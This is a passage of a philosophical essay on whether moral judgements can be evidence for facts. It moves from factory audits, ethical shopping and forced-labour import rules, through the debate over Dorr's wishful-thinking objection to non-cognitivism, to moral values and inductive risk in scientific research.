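Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, mainly made cheap jeans for the German retailer KiK. On 20 August 2012 the Italian firm RINA awarded it an SA8000 certificate, which requires factories to meet basic standards on safety, wages, working hours and child labour. On 11 September the factory burned down and more than 250 people died. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* reports that a federal inquiry found the factory had no fire alarms and both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Whatever started the fire, the locked exits are hard to reconcile with the certificate's safety requirements.

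RINA had never visited the factory. It delegated the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, which carried it out between 25 June and 5 July. RINA later said that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. But The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) quotes another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, who visited for a different company in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 and found a locked fire exit each time.

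RINA's statement could be true of what the auditors saw. A supervisor told the newspaper that managers put up first-aid boxes before inspections and put them away afterwards. A worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came. Managers also gave Shaikh forms on which workers had supposedly confirmed receiving safety training, but the workers told him they had neither had the training nor signed the forms. If managers can make a dangerous factory look safe for a day, an auditor who accurately reports what he sees that day will approve it as he would a safe one.

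The people who paid for the inspection also had a reason to want a favourable result. Pakistan's Commerce Ministry offered factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. Inspections by RI&CA led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, while a larger firm, Bureau Veritas, awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. Other monitors found these totals suspicious, but they don't show that RI&CA was too lenient, since it may have inspected many more factories. We would need to know how many factories each firm failed and what the factories were like.

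Others then relied on the certificate. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) mentions it, along with four of the company's own audits, the last in December 2011, in explaining why KiK had placed its orders in good faith. The factory owners' lawyer cited it as proof that they had run a model business. A shopper who trusted KiK because KiK trusted RINA would have been relying indirectly on what RI&CA saw in those ten days or so.

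We cannot infer from one disaster how reliable SA8000 certificates are in general. More than 3,000 factories in 66 countries had one at the time, and the Karachi case shows only that a factory with locked exits could get one. To estimate the likelihood ratio, someone would have to investigate a sample of factories with and without certificates, using methods managers could not prepare for. The certificate is also evidence about safety in a sewing factory on particular days, not about who picked the cotton.

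Membership of an ethical scheme can even be a sign of worse conduct. Kingston (2020), in *Shopping with a Conscience*, cites evidence that, at least before 2002, chemical companies in their industry's "Responsible Care" programme were more likely to be serious polluters than companies outside it.

Kingston also describes shopping guides that combine many moral standards in one score. The British guide Ethical Consumer lowered companies' ratings on human rights and workers' rights just for doing business in China, Israel or Russia. It marked down Coca-Cola because some of its products contain gelatin. A shopper who sees a low score cannot tell whether it reflects forced labour, gelatin or business in one of those countries.

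### What to do when you cannot know

Kingston compares consumers to a soldier who must lead her team across a minefield with a bad map. The map shows mines where there are none and leaves out real ones. She could keep using it and try to improve it, ignore it, leave the mine clearing to a better-equipped team behind her, or avoid the area. The best choice depends on how bad the map is and how burdensome it is to use.

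He thinks consumers' maps are very bad. The iPhone 6, for example, contained parts from 785 suppliers in 31 countries. Even a consumer who knew where a product came from might not know what would happen if people stopped buying it. *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (2017), an earlier article by Kingston, discusses minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where militias made money by taxing small-scale miners. When electronics companies began to avoid these minerals, violence increased in many areas, as militias turned to looting farming communities instead.

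One response is to avoid global supply chains and buy only from local producers. Kingston argues that this does not make a buyer blameless either, because millions of very poor people depend on global trade and would suffer if customers abandoned it. He recommends what he calls "consumption with relinquishment", which means buying without trying to trace each product's history and giving the time and money saved to people better placed to deal with the problem. In one survey he cites, the clothes that Ethical Consumer rated highest typically cost 150 per cent more than those it rated lowest. If an ordinary shirt costs £12, the highly rated one would cost £30. On Kingston's view, the shopper has at least as much moral reason to buy the £12 shirt and give £18 to an organisation that fights forced labour as to buy the £30 one.

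It may be just as hard to know which organisations do any good. Kingston replies that a donor can choose one problem and study it properly, while a shopper has to keep up with a different supply chain for every product. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people will study the problem and give the money. A shopper who buys the cheap shirt and keeps the £18 is practising what Kingston calls "cavalier consumption". Kingston mentions an experiment in which people who had received an organic cotton towel were less likely to give money to refugees than people who had received an ordinary one. He uses it as a possible objection to ethical shopping, but admits that nobody knows whether relinquishment has the same effect.

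Kingston limits his argument to cases where buyers know little. It is much weaker for meat, since anyone can tell that a can of chilli contains it, and for local companies whose bad practices customers can see. It should also be weaker for this shirt if the friend's shipping record is reliable, because a buyer who usually can't trust her information should still avoid a product when she has good evidence against it.

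If the shopper has no such record and follows Kingston's advice, he may be right that it is fine to buy the shirt and give away the savings. But he would reach the same verdict about every shirt whose history he could not trace, including those made with forced labour. Because his verdict depends on his ignorance about the cotton, he cannot learn anything about the cotton from it.

### A legal presumption of forced labour

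Governments also have to act without knowing whether goods were made with forced labour. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, American officials presume that forced labour went into any goods that come wholly or partly from Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, or from any company on a government list. This presumption took effect on 21 June 2022 (US Trade Representative, *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update*, 2025), and officials keep the goods out unless the importer rebuts it. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), importers of goods from newly listed companies must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the supply chain is free of forced labour.

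The rule can apply to a shirt that was never in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Five More Priority Enforcement Sectors for Forced Labor Law* points out that officials may detain goods from a second country if the materials came from Xinjiang. The UFLPA Entity List is also growing. Thompson Hine's *DHS Updates UFLPA Entity List with 43 Additional Chinese Companies* (2026) reports that 43 companies joined it on 3 August 2026, bringing the total to 187. Thompson Hine reports that three more followed on 29 October.

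The presumption settles what officials should do when nobody has proved anything either way, but not who picked the cotton in a particular shirt. From 21 June, when it took effect, importers had to prove their case. Nobody learned anything new that day about bales that were already in a warehouse, so the chance that forced labourers had picked them was the same as the day before.

A company's place on the list is different, because officials need grounds for putting it there. They may have found, for example, that it buys materials from Xinjiang, or that it works with the regional government to move Uyghurs and members of other persecuted groups to jobs elsewhere. If their investigations are at all reliable, a buyer who learns that a company is on the list should be more suspicious of its goods. But the evidence comes from the investigations, and would be just as strong if the law contained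 no presumption.

It can make sense to stop goods that are probably clean. Suppose that letting in a shipment made with forced labour is nine times as bad as stopping one made without it. Officials should then stop any shipment with more than a 10 per cent chance of forced labour. If the chance is 20 per cent, they are right to stop it, although four out of five such shipments are clean. An official who argued "I was right to stop this shipment, so forced labour went into it" would make the same mistake as the shopper but reach the opposite conclusion. The shopper cannot infer much from finding the shirt on sale, since officials may never have traced the cotton.

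The demand for strong evidence also makes sense where forced labour is common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 per cent of the cotton from some area involved forced labour. The informed assistant's approval, which lowered the chance of forced labour from 20 to 2.7 per cent for an ordinary shirt, would lower it only from 90 to 50 per cent for a shirt made with this cotton. To lower it to 5 per cent, an importer would need evidence 171 times as likely if the cotton did not involve forced labour as if it did. Two independent approvals as good as the assistant's would be only 81 times as likely, but three would be more than enough.

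## Is the inference wishful thinking if moral judgements are not beliefs?

The calculations about the shirt treated "it is fine to buy this" as something the shopper can believe with more or less confidence, like the claim that paid workers picked the cotton. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists think that people who utter moral sentences are typically expressing states of mind that are not beliefs. When the shopper calls the purchase fine, he may be expressing approval of it, or a plan that allows it. If so, it is hard to see how his verdict could give him a reason to believe anything about the cotton.

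Older non-cognitivists, such as A. J. Ayer, denied that moral sentences can be true or false. Schroeder explains in *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking* (2009) that later non-cognitivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, allow that moral sentences can be true, but hold that accepting one means having an attitude that resembles a desire. On hybrid views, a moral judgement combines such an attitude with an ordinary belief. These views largely escape the problem of wishful thinking because the belief can support a factual conclusion, but pure non-cognitivists need another answer.

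### Edgar and the liars

Dorr (2002), in *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, turns the difficulty into an objection to non-cognitivism. His example is this argument:

- If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will face punishment in the afterlife.
- Lying is wrong.
- So the souls of liars will face punishment in the afterlife.

A man called Edgar accepts the first premise because people he regards as authorities have told him so. At first, he sees nothing wrong with lying and has no good reason to think that liars face punishment. Then he reads some moral philosophy, thinks about his moral commitments, and comes to accept that lying is wrong. He draws the conclusion from the two premises.

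Dorr thinks Edgar may be perfectly rational. But if accepting that lying is wrong is only a change of attitude, Edgar learned nothing about the afterlife when he accepted it. He has changed his views about the world so that they, in Dorr's words, "cohere with [his] desires and feelings", which is wishful thinking. Non-cognitivists must therefore condemn a rational inference, so Dorr concludes that their view is false.

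Dorr grants that non-cognitivists may be able to solve an older difficulty, the Frege–Geach problem. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, liars will face punishment" is not expressing disapproval of lying, so non-cognitivists have to explain what "lying is wrong" means after "if", and why Edgar's argument is valid.

Schroeder points out that even if they can, Edgar could still give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. Suppose he had accepted the first premise only because he was sure that lying was not wrong, as someone might say "if the moon is made of green cheese, I am a billy goat". Once he changed his mind about lying, he should drop that premise. Dorr's example avoids this because what the authorities told Edgar gives him separate grounds for the premise.

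If moral judgements are beliefs, we can calculate what Edgar should conclude. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that liars face punishment if lying is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. When his credence that lying is wrong was 0.1, his credence that liars face punishment was 0.18. If his reading raises his credence that lying is wrong to 0.8, his credence that liars face punishment rises to 0.74. A non-cognitivist who wants to use this calculation has to explain what a credence of 0.8 that lying is wrong could be, if it is not confidence in a matter of fact.

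### Looking for factual evidence

David Enoch replied in 2003 that when Edgar changes his attitude, he can learn a new fact, that he disapproves of lying. Enoch argues that whatever justifies the first premise will also justify the claim "if I disapprove of lying, liars will face punishment". For example, Edgar may have noticed that every act he considers wrong leads to punishment. Since he disapproved of all those acts, he also has evidence that acts he disapproves of lead to punishment.

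Schroeder objects that by the same reasoning, anyone could conclude that acts are wrong exactly when he or she disapproves of them. Edgar can also be mistaken about his own attitudes. Suppose a trusted psychotherapist has wrongly convinced him that he disapproves of viewing pornography, and he thinks that people who view it go unpunished. He then has a counterexample to the claim about what he disapproves of, but not to the claim about what is wrong. Finally, evidence for one generalisation may not support another. If we watch many eagles fly, we can reasonably conclude that eagles fly, but not that all birds do, even though eagles are birds.

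When Edgar relies on testimony for the first premise, as he does in Dorr's example, Enoch needs a different claim, of the form "if Jack thinks that lying is wrong, liars will face punishment". This does not cover every case either. If Jack is a teacher who knows how the afterlife works but has never made up his mind about lying, he has no opinion about it for Edgar to learn from.

Lenman (2003), in *Noncognitivism and Wishfulness*, argues that non-cognitivists can defend many inferences from moral premises to facts, and that we should doubt the rest whatever we think moral judgements are. In his clearest example, which Schroeder quotes, we believe that Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments and that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks one of them. We infer that Derek never does wrong, so if looking at a woman lustfully is wrong, he never does it. We also believe that looking lustfully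 breaks the Commandments, so we conclude that it is wrong and that Derek never does it. This inference is harmless because we could have reached the same conclusion about Derek from the factual premises that he never breaks the Commandments and that looking lustfully breaks them.

Lenman thinks Edgar is irrational by anybody's standards if he has no factual route of this kind to his conclusion. This view resembles the principle of mediated access, and it gives the right result for the father and the bomb. But Schroeder argues that to apply it to every case, Lenman must assume that people are justified in a moral view only if they derive it from a complete moral theory and some facts. Hardly anyone accepts a theory that specifies exactly which acts are wrong. Philosophers who think some moral claims need no support from other claims would also reject Lenman's assumption, whether or not they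 are non-cognitivists.

Lenman could more easily defend the weaker principle that whatever justifies both of Edgar's premises also justifies his conclusion, by way of those premises. But Lenman needs a second argument for the conclusion, one that does not use the moral premise. We do not demand a second argument elsewhere, and could not, because if every argument needed another for the same conclusion, we would need infinitely many.

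Other defenders of non-cognitivism have questioned whether Edgar's inference is rational. They then have to explain why it seems so much better than the fish argument.

### Do cognitivists have the same problem?

Mark Budolfson, who devised the example of Richard the T-shirt printer, argues that Dorr's objection confuses two meanings of "evidence". Guan (2014) explains the argument in *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism*. If evidence means observations, Edgar acquires none about the afterlife even if moral judgements are beliefs, since he has only read some philosophy and thought about it. If evidence includes new information we can get by thinking, a cognitivist can say that Edgar has acquired some. But Budolfson thinks a non-cognitivist who has solved the Frege–Geach problem can say this too.

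We can learn facts by thinking. Suppose a woman knows that every raffle ticket with a prime number wins a prize. She works out that 223 is prime and infers that ticket 223 wins. She has observed nothing new about the tickets, but she has good reason to believe her conclusion.

A cognitivist can say that Edgar's reflection works like the woman's arithmetic, which is useful only if it tends to get the number right. If careful thinkers are more likely to conclude that lying is wrong when it is wrong than when it is not, Edgar's conclusion is evidence that lying is wrong, and so that liars face punishment. It is less clear what a non-cognitivist can say, because a change of attitude does not obviously get anything right. Budolfson has shown that cognitivists also need to explain why Edgar is rational, but they have an easier explanation available.

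Guan also describes a reply by Robert Mabrito, who compares two people. Rachel hears that John is in his office or the library, then hears that he is not in the library, and concludes that he is in his office. Jennifer comes to want a promotion badly because her circumstances have changed, and then comes to believe that she will get it. Dorr can explain why only Rachel is rational, since Jennifer has acquired a desire but no relevant belief or evidence. Mabrito thinks a simpler rule explains this equally well: people can become justified in believing something only if they acquire evidence for it or come to accept claims that entail it. Jennifer does neither, but Edgar has come to accept claims that entail his conclusion, so he satisfies the rule even if one of those claims expresses an attitude.

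However, the rule states only what is necessary for a belief to become justified. Suppose Jennifer decides, for no reason, that she always gets what she wants. She now accepts claims that entail that she will get the promotion, but her belief that she will get it is no more rational than before. Mabrito has shown that Edgar's inference may survive Dorr's objection, but has not shown that the inference is rational.

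Guan concludes that Dorr has made the Frege–Geach problem harder instead of finding a separate one. Non-cognitivists have to explain both how moral claims can entail factual ones and how such an entailment can justify us in believing a fact.

### Having good reasons and using them

A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty, but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. Philosophers say that her belief has propositional justification, because she has good reasons for it, but lacks doxastic justification, because she does not hold it for those reasons. In *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, Patterson (2023) argues that several replies to Dorr fail because they overlook this distinction.

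Edgar's belief that liars face punishment seems rational because he infers it from his two premises. Enoch offers him a different argument, about what he disapproves of, but Edgar may never have thought of it. Lenman's factual premises may also support the conclusion, but someone who reaches it through a moral premise still relies on that premise. Patterson says that if he relies on the factual premises as well, his thinking is only partly wishful.

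Patterson makes a similar objection to Mabrito. If his rule concerns having good reasons, it is plausible but does not address the problem. If it concerns moving from having no good reasons to believing something for good reasons, Patterson thinks it is false, because someone can hold a belief dogmatically and later base it on good reasons without needing new evidence at that point.

Patterson's distinction works well against Enoch and Lenman, who defend Edgar by finding him another argument, but less well against Budolfson and Mabrito, who defend the inference he actually makes. To answer Budolfson and Mabrito, Patterson relies on the claim that an attitude is the wrong kind of thing to base a belief on. One possible reason, which Patterson takes from Donald Davidson by way of James Pryor, is that only a state that represents the world as being a certain way can stand in logical relations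 to a belief. But if non-cognitivists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, as Dorr grants, attitudes can stand in such relations too, and Patterson needs a different reason for the claim.

### What is wrong with wishful thinking?

In *Non-Cognitivism and the Problem of Moral-Based Epistemic Reasons*, Long agrees with Dorr that non-cognitivism is false but thinks Dorr's argument needs repair. Even wishful thinking can take the form of a valid argument: "If I hope that they will accept my proposal, they will. I hope that they will. So they will." It would be irrational to accept both premises but not the conclusion, so Long infers that the mistake is accepting the first premise. Likewise, if Edgar's inference is wishful, his mistake was accepting the claim about what happens if lying is wrong, which he did before he changed his mind about lying.

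This seems right about the proposal. If the committee had promised to accept any proposal whose author was hopeful, the argument would have nothing wrong with it. It is wishful because committees do not accept proposals on that basis.

Long's own objection is that if non-cognitivism is true, "lying is wrong" cannot be a reason to believe anything, not even a bad one. If someone asks why we should believe that liars face punishment, "because lying is wrong" is at least an intelligible answer, whereas "because boo to lying" is not. But Long also assumes that non-cognitivists have solved the Frege–Geach problem. A full solution would explain what "lying is wrong" means after "because" as well as after "if", so Long's objection adds little to that problem.

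Schroeder suggests another reply, which neither Enoch nor Lenman had tried. Non-cognitivists could agree that Edgar forms a factual belief partly because of an attitude, but deny that this is wishful thinking. Wishful thinkers believe something because they want it to be true, as Jennifer does. Edgar need not want liars to suffer, and he may dread it if he has told many lies himself. His belief also depends on the "if" claim, but it is hard to say how much until non-cognitivists have explained what it is to accept such a claim.

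Schroeder does not claim this reply succeeds. Non-cognitivists would have to explain what is wrong with ordinary wishful thinking and what it is to have evidence for a moral view. The second looks especially hard. Suppose Edgar came to disapprove of lying because somebody put a drug in his tea. If moral judgements are beliefs, the drug gave him no reason to think lying is wrong, so he should not draw any conclusion about the afterlife. A non-cognitivist has to explain why disapproval that comes from reflection is different. Perhaps it fits better with Edgar's other attitudes, but it is not obvious why this should make it a better guide to the fate of liars.

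A successful reply might also weaken the case for non-cognitivism. Its defenders often argue that moral judgements motivate people and beliefs alone do not, so moral judgements cannot be beliefs. If moral attitudes can respond to evidence and justify factual conclusions, they do much of what beliefs do, and critics can ask why they are not beliefs that motivate people.

### Barber's opposite use of non-cognitivism

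Dorr rejects non-cognitivism because it would make inferences from moral claims to facts irrational. Barber thinks that such inferences really are illegitimate, at least when they conflict with science, and so counts this consequence in the view's favour. He describes four kinds of anti-realist who can explain why a moral conviction is no evidence against the fish studies:

- Non-cognitivists can say that moral judgements are not the sort of thing that can be true, so we cannot use them to establish truths.
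- Subjectivists can say that moral judgements are too closely tied to our own inclinations to tell us about the rest of the world.
- Moral sceptics can say that we have hardly any evidence for our moral judgements.
- Error theorists can say that our moral judgements are not true.

Many non-cognitivists view judgements about evidence in a similar way to moral judgements, which complicates the first explanation. Barber notes that, for some of them, someone who calls science immune to moral refutation is making a commitment to keep ethics out of scientific reasoning, not describing a fact that needs explaining.

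Moral realists also find the fish argument absurd, so Barber needs to explain why their reaction does not depend on their theory. He suggests that we are all anti-realists without realising it. Psychologists often attribute unconscious beliefs to people, and non-cognitivists already think that most people misunderstand their own moral judgements.

Basl and Coons reply that unconscious anti-realism would explain too much. If we secretly thought that moral claims were false or baseless, we would hesitate to accept any of them, but we argue about which are better supported. They compare this explanation to supposing that Americans don't cycle to work because they are afraid of wheeled vehicles, which would fail to explain why cars are popular.

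Basl and Coons argue that if we were secretly subjectivists, we should be more willing to infer facts about ourselves from our moral judgements. But the bystander on the riverbank cannot use the duty to save Sally as evidence of being able to save her. They also object that a subjectivist would have to call inferences like Smart Alec's invalid, when these inferences are plainly valid.

A subjectivist can explain the shopper's mistake better. If "wrong" means "something I disapprove of", the shopper's bridging claim becomes "if prisoners had picked this cotton, I would disapprove of buying the shirt". This is false, because he would disapprove only if he found out, so his argument is valid but has a false premise. But the same translation turns Edgar's first premise into the strange claim that if Edgar disapproves of lying, liars will face punishment, so this explanation makes Edgar's reasoning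 look equally bad.

Basl and Coons make two objections to the idea that we are secretly non-cognitivists. First, if we were, we would be puzzled by the argument "If stealing causes unhappiness, it is wrong; stealing causes unhappiness; so stealing is wrong." Philosophers had to work hard to explain how this argument could be valid if non-cognitivism is true, but ordinary speakers see no difficulty. Second, we think it legitimate to infer facts from moral claims when we are certain of those claims or are assuming them for the sake of argument. Barber makes an exception for God's word about eating fish, and Basl and Coons complain that he never reconciles this with his non-cognitivist explanation. He could perhaps answer that the evidence would be that God said it, but that would not help with moral claims we are certain of for other reasons.

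### Why the two intuitions differ

Dorr's intuition about Edgar and Barber's about the fish-eater can both be right, because the two people reached their moral premises in different ways. Edgar decided that lying is wrong without assuming anything about the afterlife, whereas the fish-eater decided that eating fish is permissible by assuming that fish feel little pain. If Edgar had condemned lying only because he already believed that God punishes liars, his inference would be as circular as the fish-eater's.

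The bridging claims also work differently. The fish-eater has to consider what fish feel before reaching a verdict, but Edgar can judge lying before considering what happens to liars, because the punishment is supposed to follow from the wrongness of lying. He also avoids Vacchablogga's dilemma, since his verdict does not depend on what happens to liars, and he can still defend the bridging claim because he learned it from other people.

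A similar inference is possible without an afterlife. Suppose a pupil knows that the head teacher is a good judge of right and wrong and punishes pupils for anything wrong they do in school. He wonders whether to sell his place in the lunch queue, which nobody has ever tried. After some thought, he decides that it would be unfair to the people behind him, and so wrong, and he concludes that the head teacher would punish him. He has used moral reflection to make a prediction, without assuming that prediction when he reflected. Basl and Coons's reply to Smart Alec does not apply either, because the pupil knows that the school could have had a more lenient head teacher.

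But the pupil's reflection helps him only because the head teacher is likely to judge the sale as he does. He could leave open whether selling his place is wrong and ask only whether the head teacher would think so. His disapproval would still be a good clue, just as the subjects' belief that their regime was oppressive helps to predict a revolt. A non-cognitivist can therefore accept the inference, since the pupil's attitude is evidence of the head teacher's. This is close to Enoch's reply to Dorr, which works here because the pupil has reason to think the head teacher shares his outlook.

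Edgar's inference is harder for a non-cognitivist to accept if the punishment depends on whether lying really is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it. Plausible examples of this are hard to find outside religion, but Dorr needs only one that someone could rationally believe, even if it is false, and a person with trusted religious teachers probably could believe this one. The shopper has no comparable reason to believe that something keeps prisoners out of the cotton fields whenever their work would make his purchase wrong.

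## Moral values in scientific research

A customs official can rightly stop a shipment of cotton that has a 20 per cent chance of involving forced labour, while believing that it is probably clean. How likely it is that forced labourers picked the cotton is a separate question from whether that likelihood justifies stopping the shipment. In scientific research, too, somebody must judge how strong the evidence for a hypothesis is, and somebody must decide whether it is strong enough to act on. When Barber says that science is immune to moral refutation, he means only that moral convictions do not affect the strength of the evidence. He accepts that they can properly affect whether we adopt a theory and base policies on it.

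### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot do their work without making moral judgements. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, using Carl Hempel's name for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner does not rely on the familiar point that scientists' values influence which problems they study, because a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science begins.

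To work out how sure we need to be before acting on a hypothesis, let p be the probability that it is true, a the loss if we act on it and it is false, and b the loss if we do not act on it and it is true.

| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| We act on it | no loss | a |
| We do not act on it | b | no loss |

If we act, our expected loss is (1 − p) × a. If we do not act, it is p × b. Acting is better when

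(1 − p) × a < p × b

Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + b), so we should act when

p > a/(a + b)

Suppose we are testing the hypothesis that a drug is safe, and selling a dangerous drug would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Then a is 99 and b is 1, so we should sell the drug only if the probability that it is safe is above 99 per cent. If selling a defective batch of buckles is only three times as bad as scrapping a good one, a 75 per cent probability that the batch is good is enough. The customs official's threshold of 10 per cent comes from the same formula, with a as 1 and b as 9.

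The threshold can change even if the evidence stays the same. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, gives the example of a new treatment for a disease that is usually fatal and has no other treatment. Withholding a safe drug is then much worse than it would be for a mild disease, so we can reasonably accept weaker evidence. If b rises from 1 to 20, the threshold falls from 99 per cent to about 83 per cent, so a drug with a 95 per cent chance of being safe now passes. Being more ill gives patients a better reason to take the drug, but no more reason to believe that it is safe.

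### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. For example, a toxicologist would report that a drug has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, and a regulator would decide whether that is high enough to approve it.

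Rudner had anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who assigns a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. But we can be 95 per cent confident that a drug is safe without first accepting a second hypothesis about the evidence. Publishing the figure, however, is an act that can do harm if the figure is wrong.

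Douglas's better reply is that scientists make many uncertain choices before they have any probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas describes a study of the pollutant dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years, and pathologists then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Pathologists reassessed the female rats' slides in 1980 and 1990, and reached different totals each time. The seven who did so in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not agree and resorted to majority votes.

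If pathologists count every doubtful slide as cancer, they will miss few tumours but may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needlessly expensive regulation. If they count none, the public may be left with too little protection. Douglas argues that pathologists should therefore consider how bad each mistake would be. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because pathologists would have recognised other signs of poisoning in the livers of rats on the two higher doses.

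This advice risks counting the same concern twice. Suppose ten slides clearly show cancer and six are doubtful, and a cautious pathologist reports sixteen cancers. A regulator takes this as the best estimate and then applies a cautious threshold too. Concern for public health has now raised the apparent danger and also lowered the level of danger at which the regulator will act. The pathologist could avoid this by reporting ten clear cases and six doubtful ones.

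But somebody still has to decide which slides are doubtful, and a long study involves more choices of this kind than any report can list. Winsberg (2025) argues in *Managing Values in Science* that scientists cannot in practice "package" the relevant values and hand them to policymakers, and that the public cannot package its own values for scientists either. If he is right, a regulator may be unable to tell how much caution has already gone into a published figure, though the number of tumours in the rats still does not depend on how much anyone fears dioxin.

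### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas distinguishes two roles that moral values can play in research. A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist rejects an experiment because it would make primates suffer. It plays an indirect role when it helps us decide whether we have enough evidence. For instance, concern for patients can raise the amount of evidence needed to call a drug safe without being evidence that the drug is dangerous.

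According to Douglas, values may play a direct role when scientists choose projects and methods, or decide what to do with their results. But when scientists assess evidence, moral values should play only an indirect role. Otherwise a preference for a particular result could count as a reason to believe it, which would be wishful thinking.

Kevin Elliott and others object that the distinction is unclear, and that it is hard to apply because we cannot observe how scientists reason. Douglas suggests looking at how they respond to new evidence. Suppose a drug is 95 per cent likely to be safe, and a toxicologist refuses to call it safe because she requires 99 per cent. If new trials raise the probability to 99.5 per cent, she should change her mind. If she still refuses, either she requires more certainty than she said, or she is treating her dislike of the drug as evidence against it.

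However, plain wishful thinking may not be the main danger. Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, points out that people with strong values often do not want to believe that the world already lives up to those values. Feminists who think that women ought to be free from rape do not want to believe that women already are. They may be more tempted to believe facts that would support their values, such as that women's small share of political leadership is not due to a lack of ability.

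Anderson thinks critics should fear dogmatism, which means believing something whatever the evidence. People can hold both moral and factual beliefs dogmatically. Anderson therefore proposes the test that values must not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion".

### Research on divorce

Anderson applies this test to *Separating Together*, a 1997 book about families after divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Researchers who regard lifelong marriage as the ideal tend to ask whether divorce harms parents and children. Stewart's team did not assume that a family is worse the less it resembles this ideal. Diggin says the team started from the belief that divorce is not inherently bad, but Anderson reports that its members were at first unsure whether divorce helped or hurt women.

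This outlook led Stewart's team to ask how people differed in their experience of divorce, and how that experience changed over the years. The usual approach was to compare divorced and non-divorced families. Anderson likens this to measuring the value of hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them, since the marriages that end in divorce were usually in trouble already.

It also changed what data the team collected. Like other researchers, they recorded illness, money problems and children's behaviour, but they also asked people how they felt about their lives. Seventy per cent of the women thought that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money than before but were pleased to control it themselves. Researchers who thought of divorce only as a trauma would have had little reason to ask about improvements. If they did not ask, their failure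 to find any would be no evidence that there were none.

Stewart's team still had to avoid choosing people who would confirm its own view. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who argued that divorce scars children for life, had studied people in a clinical setting, where people coping badly are more likely to appear. Stewart's team found its families through court records. Anderson blames the bias in Wallerstein's results on her sample, not on her negative view of divorce.

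One of the team's unwelcome findings was that regular visits from fathers seemed to be bad for some children. The researchers looked further and found that this happened when the parents were still fighting, and that less regular visits worked better for these families. They then decided that they ought to examine welcome findings just as closely. One of these was that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. This held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, but mothers who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job afterwards.

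Someone who thinks divorce is always wrong could check these findings in the same records. The team's values affected what it looked for, much as a moral conviction about eating fish might lead someone to re-examine the fish studies, but those values were not evidence for its findings.

Anderson also claims that some values guide research better because they are correct. On this view, it was useful to ask people about their feelings because people really do have some authority over what is good for them. This is plausible when the question is whether divorce makes people's lives go better, which is partly a moral question. It is harder to see how it could apply to how much divorced women earn. In any case, Anderson holds that values guide researchers to useful concepts and methods, while evidence shows which answers are likely to be true.

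### Hypotheses that are partly moral

In *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, Lewens (2025) argues that values can sometimes support a scientific conclusion directly. Good moral reasoning depends on relevant reasons, not wishes. To justify using rats in a vaccine study, we might cite how many people the vaccine would help and how little the rats would suffer, but the researchers' need to relieve their boredom would be irrelevant. Some scientific hypotheses also seem to be partly moral. One example, which Lewens takes from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, is "Happiness is not always conducive to well-being." We cannot test this without deciding what well-being is, and that depends partly on what makes a life good.

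Douglas could answer that values only help us choose a definition, and that testing the hypothesis is then purely factual. For example, Public Health England at first counted any death after a positive test as a Covid death, to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. This was a practical reason for choosing the definition, but it did not help count how many people had died after a positive test.

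Lewens replies that choosing a definition is sometimes the scientific work itself. In a 2012 paper, Richard Frankham and colleagues asked how conservation biologists should define a species, and recommended definitions that would do the most to conserve biodiversity. Such decisions have consequences. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which had listed African elephants as a single vulnerable species, began to treat them as two, listing the savanna elephant as endangered and the forest elephant as critically endangered. Conservationists hoped this would lead to more protection for both.

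Lewens is right that moral claims can support a conclusion about which definition to use. But the elephants' genes, numbers and mating habits are the same under either definition. A conservationist who inferred that forest elephants rarely breed with savanna elephants from the claim that they deserve more protection would be reasoning as badly as the shopper did about the cotton. Lewens notes that Douglas has more recently stated the rule as a ban on using moral claims to confirm descriptive ones, and the elephant example does not count against that rule.

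### Is injustice evidence about the causes of poverty?

Diggin offers an example that would break even this narrower rule. It concerns the "culture of poverty", a family of theories that explain poverty by the habits of poor people. Diggin deliberately uses a crude version, and argues that it conflicts with a moral claim once we add two bridging claims:

- **Hypothesis:** Poor communities typically become or remain poor because their members are disproportionately likely to have a poor work ethic, spend unwisely or depend on welfare.
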